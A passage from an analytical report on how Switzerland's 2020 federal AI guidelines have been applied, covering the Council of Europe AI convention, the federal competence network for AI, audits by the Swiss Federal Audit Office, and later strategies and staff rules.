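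For guideline 7, on involving all stakeholders, OFCOM cited the Plateforme Tripartite, the Swiss Internet Governance Forum and the competence network. All three bring people together to discuss AI, but OFCOM did not describe any way the guideline had changed them. According to the SFAO's timeline, the Federal Council ordered the feasibility study for the competence network in December 2019, at the same time as it ordered the drafting of the guidelines, so the guidelines were not the reason the network was created.

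OFCOM gave no example for guideline 2, on regulatory conditions, or for guideline 5, on safety. Officials applied the guidelines to the design of a particular system in only one case, the expert system.

### The Council of Europe convention

OFCOM's remaining example, which has had the largest consequences, was Switzerland's part in negotiating a binding AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. That organisation set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence in early 2022 to draft the treaty, and in April the committee elected Thomas Schneider, a vice-director of OFCOM, as its chair. On 16 September the Federal Council approved the Swiss delegation's negotiating mandate. OFCOM presented both the election and the approval as applications of guideline 6, on shaping AI governance, and wrote that the Federal Council had taken the guidelines into account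 in the mandate.

The Federal Council's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2022) republished, does not mention the guidelines. It lists a foreign ministry report on AI and international rules and the digital foreign policy strategy for 2021–2024 as sources for the mandate. OFCOM's account may still be true, since officials can consult a document without mentioning it to the press, and the delegation's positions resemble the guidelines. Switzerland wanted the treaty to regulate the negative effects of AI instead of the technology itself, leave states considerable freedom and encourage innovation. It also wanted companies and non-governmental organisations to take part.

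But the working group had already argued for technology-neutral rules in 2019, and the foreign ministry's report appears to be the study of international rules that the group had requested. The mandate would probably have been much the same without the guidelines. Schneider's election is even weaker evidence, because the committee made that decision, and OFCOM was citing the election of its own vice-director to support guidelines it was supposed to be evaluating.

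In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed it in Strasbourg on 27 March (Burkhalter, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*). The convention applies mainly to state actors, so it overlaps considerably with the guidelines, but it will bind Switzerland under international law once ratified.

To bring the convention into Swiss law, the Federal Council ordered a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. Cantons, parties and interest groups can then comment on the draft before the government sends it to Parliament. According to the SFAO, the bill should set out legal measures mainly on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Guidelines 1 and 3 already address the first three. Supervision would be new, and together with binding duties it could meet the objection of the respondent who said in 2022 that a binding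 element was missing.

The bill is late, and its consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The general rules are to cover only areas that affect fundamental rights. The government wants to make other changes sector by sector as far as possible, despite what most of the federal bodies told OFCOM in 2024. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that guidelines and voluntary commitments are to supplement the binding rules. OFCOM has also published a toolkit to help companies and associations write their own AI codes. This extends soft law to the private actors whom the 2020 guidelines leave out, though compliance is voluntary.

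Switzerland will also host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The summit fits guideline 7, in which the Federal Council set out to strengthen Geneva as a centre of digital governance, but there is no agreement on what Switzerland should seek there. In July 2026 Rösti said international governance of AI is positive if it is "minimal", as quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that members from all parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, wanted the summit to focus on the global risks of AI. In November the Federal Council opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the motion's aim, and both sides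 of this dispute could cite guideline 6.

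## What audits, the competence network and later rules show

When the Federal Council adopted the guidelines, it gave no office the job of helping project teams apply them. The Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (CNAI), through which the federal administration shares knowledge about AI, came closest to that role. OFCOM wrote in *AI guidelines*, its web page on the first review, that the network could help make the guidelines better known.

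### A network with two hubs

On 4 December 2020, nine days after adopting the guidelines, the Federal Council approved a feasibility study with five options for organising AI expertise. They ranged from letting offices carry on as before to creating a competence centre that could fund projects. The Federal Council chose a middle option, a network, and in August 2021 told the Federal Statistical Office to build it. The network began work in July 2022, according to the SFAO's timeline.

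A small secretariat at the Statistical Office answered inquiries, compiled a common AI vocabulary and kept a list of federal AI projects. Two expert hubs supported it:

- The algorithms hub was the Statistical Office's data science centre, which builds simple trial versions of AI systems so that other offices can find out whether an idea works.
- The law hub brought together lawyers from the foreign ministry and the Federal Office of Justice, in cooperation with OFCOM, to answer fundamental legal questions about AI.

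The hubs worked largely on their own and on a "best effort" basis, so other offices were not entitled to their help. The network also had a community of practice where specialists told each other about their AI projects, but the SFAO found that this had so far done little to build skills across the administration.

OFCOM had expected the law hub to apply the guidelines in AI projects, but there is little sign that this became a regular task. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a plan for reforming the network, does not mention the guidelines in its description of the hub. They appear only in the background chapter, as evidence that the Federal Council recognised early that AI was important.

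### The evaluation of 2024

The network's founders intended it for specialists who build their own AI systems. Within months of its launch, ChatGPT gave every federal employee a reason to ask about AI. Inquiries "exploded", as the Chancellery put it, but the secretariat's resources stayed the same.

The Statistical Office evaluated the network in mid-2024 and concluded that it had broadly fulfilled its mandate. The SFAO later called this evaluation independent, which overstates its independence, since the Statistical Office ran the network. However, a working group with members from every department took part, and the office did criticise the lack of transparency about AI in the administration and call for clearer roles.

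The Chancellery's plan of 12 December 2025 sets out the lessons in more detail. Knowledge-sharing worked very well, but the network had too few resources, and some important subjects had no hub. The secretariat could not decide questions of responsibility or issue binding instructions, and it had no systematic way to refer a matter upwards when offices could not reach a decision. It also had to persuade the hubs' home offices to spend staff time on other people's projects.

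The CNAI's lack of authority matters most for the guidelines. If two officials had disagreed about whether guideline 3 allowed a neural network, they could have asked the CNAI how other teams had handled the question, but the CNAI could not have decided it for them.

### An incomplete project list

Offices did not have to report their AI projects to the network. Its list contained 85 projects in December 2024, while the SFAO assumed that the administration had started far more than 100. Sensitive or troubled projects were probably more likely to be missing, because offices had less reason to publicise them. The Chancellery concluded that the list was valuable for informing outsiders but too incomplete to use for governance.

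Members of Parliament had raised this problem early. On 28 September 2022 Min Li Marti, a Social Democrat in the National Council, asked the government how current the list was and when it would be complete. In 2023 members called on the government to ensure that the list was complete (item 23.3566) and asked whether the CNAI had enough resources (item 23.7392).

The government has since conceded both points but acted on them only in part. The 2024 evaluation proposed examining a duty to report AI projects. The Chancellery's 2025 plan keeps the list without such a duty, and the Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (2025) still described submissions as voluntary when it published the list as open data that December. Other members of Parliament wanted a federal AI centre or an AI office. The Chancellery ruled out a separate office in the short term, on the grounds that questions about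 AI involve too many disciplines for one body to handle.

The SFAO lists fifteen parliamentary items on AI from 2022 to 2024, and none of their titles mentions the guidelines. The titles are weak evidence, but they suggest that members of parliament who wanted more control over federal AI looked to registers, new institutions and legislation.

### The chatbot projects

The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the synergies in the use of artificial intelligence* (February 2025) examined how the competence network helped projects. It identified 21 AI chatbots in the administration, some still in development. Most were for public websites and involved low costs and risks. The few that needed strict security and control over data were all unfinished. Costs ranged from 9,000 francs to 3 million francs.

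The project teams learned from each other mainly through direct contact. The CNAI introduced them but played no further part. The auditors found that the CNAI had not completely fulfilled its mandate. The Statistical Office's assessment was less harsh, but both blamed a lack of resources.

The auditors wanted the administration to provide tools on legal bases, data protection and infrastructure as quickly as possible. They described the framework conditions for AI as "still pending" and hoped these would standardise how offices deal with legal and ethical issues, among other things. The guidelines had given teams principles more than four years earlier, but the teams still lacked the kind of practical aids that officials had requested in OFCOM's 2022 survey.

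### The move to the Federal Chancellery

On 1 February 2026 the competence network's contact point moved from the Statistical Office to the Federal Chancellery. The Federal Council amended the Digitalisation Ordinance to make this change, which it announced in *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). The Chancellery already coordinates the administration's digital transformation, so it can take disputes to the bodies that steer federal IT. Offices with relevant expertise now cover seven fields, including procurement, security and staff skills. The Statistical Office remains responsible for data science.

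The move addresses the lack of authority more than the lack of staff. The Chancellery planned for 2.5 full-time posts at the contact point and expected day-to-day operations, such as answering inquiries, to take about 40% of staff time. That equals one full-time person for the whole federal administration. The contact point neither runs nor funds AI projects, and it gives no technical advice. The Federal Council postponed its funding decision until spring 2026 and warned that funding would largely determine how quickly and fully the plans could go ahead.

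The Chancellery also suggested measuring the network's success with indicators such as the number of listed projects, answered inquiries and active members, and user satisfaction. These indicators do not measure whether an office's systems discriminate.

### The audit of July 2025

The SFAO's second audit was part of a project in which audit offices in ten European countries examined how well governments had prepared for AI. In February and March 2025 the Swiss auditors interviewed six bodies: the Federal Chancellery, OFCOM, the Statistical Office, the Federal Office for Cybersecurity, the federal IT office (BIT) and Digital Public Services Switzerland, through which the Confederation, cantons and communes cooperate.

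The auditors did not test whether individual AI systems complied with the guidelines. Most of their interviewees coordinate digital policy or supply technology to other offices, so the audit is better evidence about the central framework than about how project teams apply it.

The SFAO considered this framework of strategy, regulation, network and infrastructure a solid foundation. But it found hardly any connection between the framework and the projects, which specialist offices had started and paid for themselves. The central fund could contribute only about one million francs. Several offices had bought their own AI hardware, while the federal IT office halted all its AI projects in 2024 until it could offer a proper service. The auditors warned of "shadow IT", systems and tools that employees use without authorisation.

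Most projects collected data and turned them into useful information. Fewer systems made or prepared administrative decisions, possibly because such systems raise more legal questions. Guidelines 3 and 4, on transparency and accountability, matter most when a system affects decisions about people. The administration has had few such systems on which to test them, which limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of a scandal.

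The SFAO found, in half a sentence, that the guidelines were still too unspecific to make the practical risks of AI projects identifiable. It added that OFCOM's monitoring reports reflected this sufficiently, but stated on the same page that those reports had identified no weaknesses. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because failing to help teams recognise risks is a weakness in guidelines meant for AI projects.

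The Chancellery and the interdepartmental working group defended the lack of a risk check designed for AI by arguing that the legal implications follow only from the specific use. That is true but a poor reason to have no check, because the risks of processing personal data also depend on the specific use, and the FADP still prescribes the steps of an impact assessment. Offices can apply their general risk tools for digital projects to AI, and the administration plans to adapt some of them.

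An annex to the audit gives further evidence that the guidelines had settled little. In 2023, the senior officials who run the departments' central staffs, known as secretaries-general, commissioned answers to sixteen questions about AI, almost three years after the guidelines took effect. They asked who ensures that federal AI applications respect fundamental rights, which supervisory tools are necessary and who is responsible for those tools. A working group replied in May 2024 that the administration had addressed the institutional side of AI, but that the competence network needed a new approach.

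The SFAO made no formal recommendation because it considered the direction sound and thought that offices could make the improvements as part of work already under way, much of which was closely connected and changing quickly. This is a reasonable argument against adding another project, but the decision left the heads of the audited offices with no specific recommendation to carry out.

In its reply, the Chancellery welcomed the decision not to ask for additional measures. It said that resources for experiments were limited and that it wanted offices to work together where possible. OFCOM agreed that the main challenge was to coordinate the projects with the framework. Neither office commented on the criticism of the guidelines, although OFCOM is responsible for monitoring them.

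### Staff rules, strategy and implementation plan

Since 2024, several documents have supplied some of the detail that the guidelines lack. The most practical is the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Fact sheet on the use of generative AI tools* (2024), which a working group in the CNAI drafted for all federal employees. It allows employees to ask a public chatbot to summarise a published report, for example, but not to translate a CV, because that contains personal data.

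The fact sheet states that the guidelines "continue to apply" and turns two of them into instructions for individuals. Employees remain responsible for the results they use and cannot delegate this responsibility to the tool, as in guideline 4. They must also be able to justify any decision based on its output, which puts guideline 3 into practice. The sheet is guidance, but many of its prohibitions repeat binding law. For example, an employee who enters secret information into a chatbot may violate official secrecy under the Criminal Code.

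The AI sub-strategy, published in English as the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Strategy Use of AI systems in the Federal Administration*, took effect on 21 March 2025. It does not cite the guidelines, but its five principles restate much of their content. It is more exact about responsibility than guideline 4, because it requires clear roles throughout a system's life and makes the body in charge answerable for the consequences. It is weaker on discrimination, which it does not mention, whereas guideline 1 requires safeguards against it. The sub-strategy instead refers offices to a federal code of conduct for data science and AI, which does include non-discrimination.

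The Chancellery considered 28 goals for the sub-strategy and gave priority to twelve. The twelve include neither a full overview of the AI systems in use nor a tool, such as a checklist, for examining whether laws are suited to AI. Yet one of the benefits the Chancellery expects is that the public will learn which AI systems the administration uses. It is hard to see how this could happen if the administration has no full overview itself.

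The sub-strategy has a firmer legal footing than the guidelines because it rests on an ordinance, but most of it sets aims rather than commands. In the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie*, the implementation plan that the Federal Council took note of in December 2025, offices are "invited" to take part. The plan contains eight measures and no dates for completing them.

Two of the measures could give project teams the practical direction that the guidelines have not. One is a digital handbook to guide employees through an AI project from procurement to operation. In the other, the Chancellery and two security offices are to turn general principles into specific requirements and build these into existing procedures, such as the federal project management method and the data protection impact assessment. Some of the results are to be directives, which could bind project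 teams more firmly than the guidelines do. The Chancellery names the Council of Europe convention, other international soft law, the sub-strategy and the code of conduct as sources for this work, but not the guidelines.

The Chancellery also said that without this measure, federal IT governance would include little specific to AI until the convention became Swiss law, which would lead to unclear responsibilities and inconsistent risk assessments. Guidelines 1 and 4 were meant to prevent these problems. Because the bill is late, offices will have to wait some time for the law to prevent them.

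None of these documents repeals the guidelines. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's web page *Artificial intelligence* still presents general AI guidelines as a "broad frame of reference" and refers employees to fact sheets for their daily work. But when the Federal Council announced the implementation plan, it said the administration follows the principles of the AI sub-strategy and did not mention the guidelines it had adopted.

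### The guide for auditors

The document that makes the most use of the guidelines comes from outside the offices that have to follow them. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, first issued on 20 May 2026, names the guidelines and the sub-strategy as the two key documents on AI in the administration. In its footnotes, the SFAO links guidelines 1, 3, 4 and 5 to particular risks, and it supplies questions that auditors can put to an office:

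- For guideline 1, they can ask whether the team checked its training data for bias, documented any corrections and tested the model for discriminatory effects.
- For guideline 3, they can ask whether the team considered if a model's accuracy justifies the loss of transparency.
- For guideline 4, they can ask which body is accountable for wrong decisions and whether technical records make those decisions traceable.
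- For guideline 5, they can ask whether the office set binding minimum requirements for reliability and decided what to do if the system misses them.

Under the question on guideline 3, the benefits office in the earlier example would still choose between the neural network and the points system itself, but it would have to give reasons for its choice. The auditors can also ask whether staff assess a system's recommendations independently or accept them without question. This second question covers the official who formally decides but approves everything, a case that guideline 4 leaves open. The SFAO took it from a checklist by the European Commission's expert group, not from the guidelines.

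The guide illustrates its approach with an invented recruitment system, an example that also shows how easily an office can relax a requirement. When planning the system, the office specifies that it should sort at least 90% of applications correctly. In testing, the system's accuracy is 85%. The office puts it into operation anyway and sets an alarm for when accuracy falls below 80%. The SFAO does not comment on the shortfall, although the office would have to explain it to answer the SFAO's own questions.

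The guide does not bind the offices or, strictly, the auditors, who choose the risks they consider most serious and record their reasons. An office will face these questions only if the SFAO audits its system, and the incomplete project list makes it harder for the auditors to know which systems exist.
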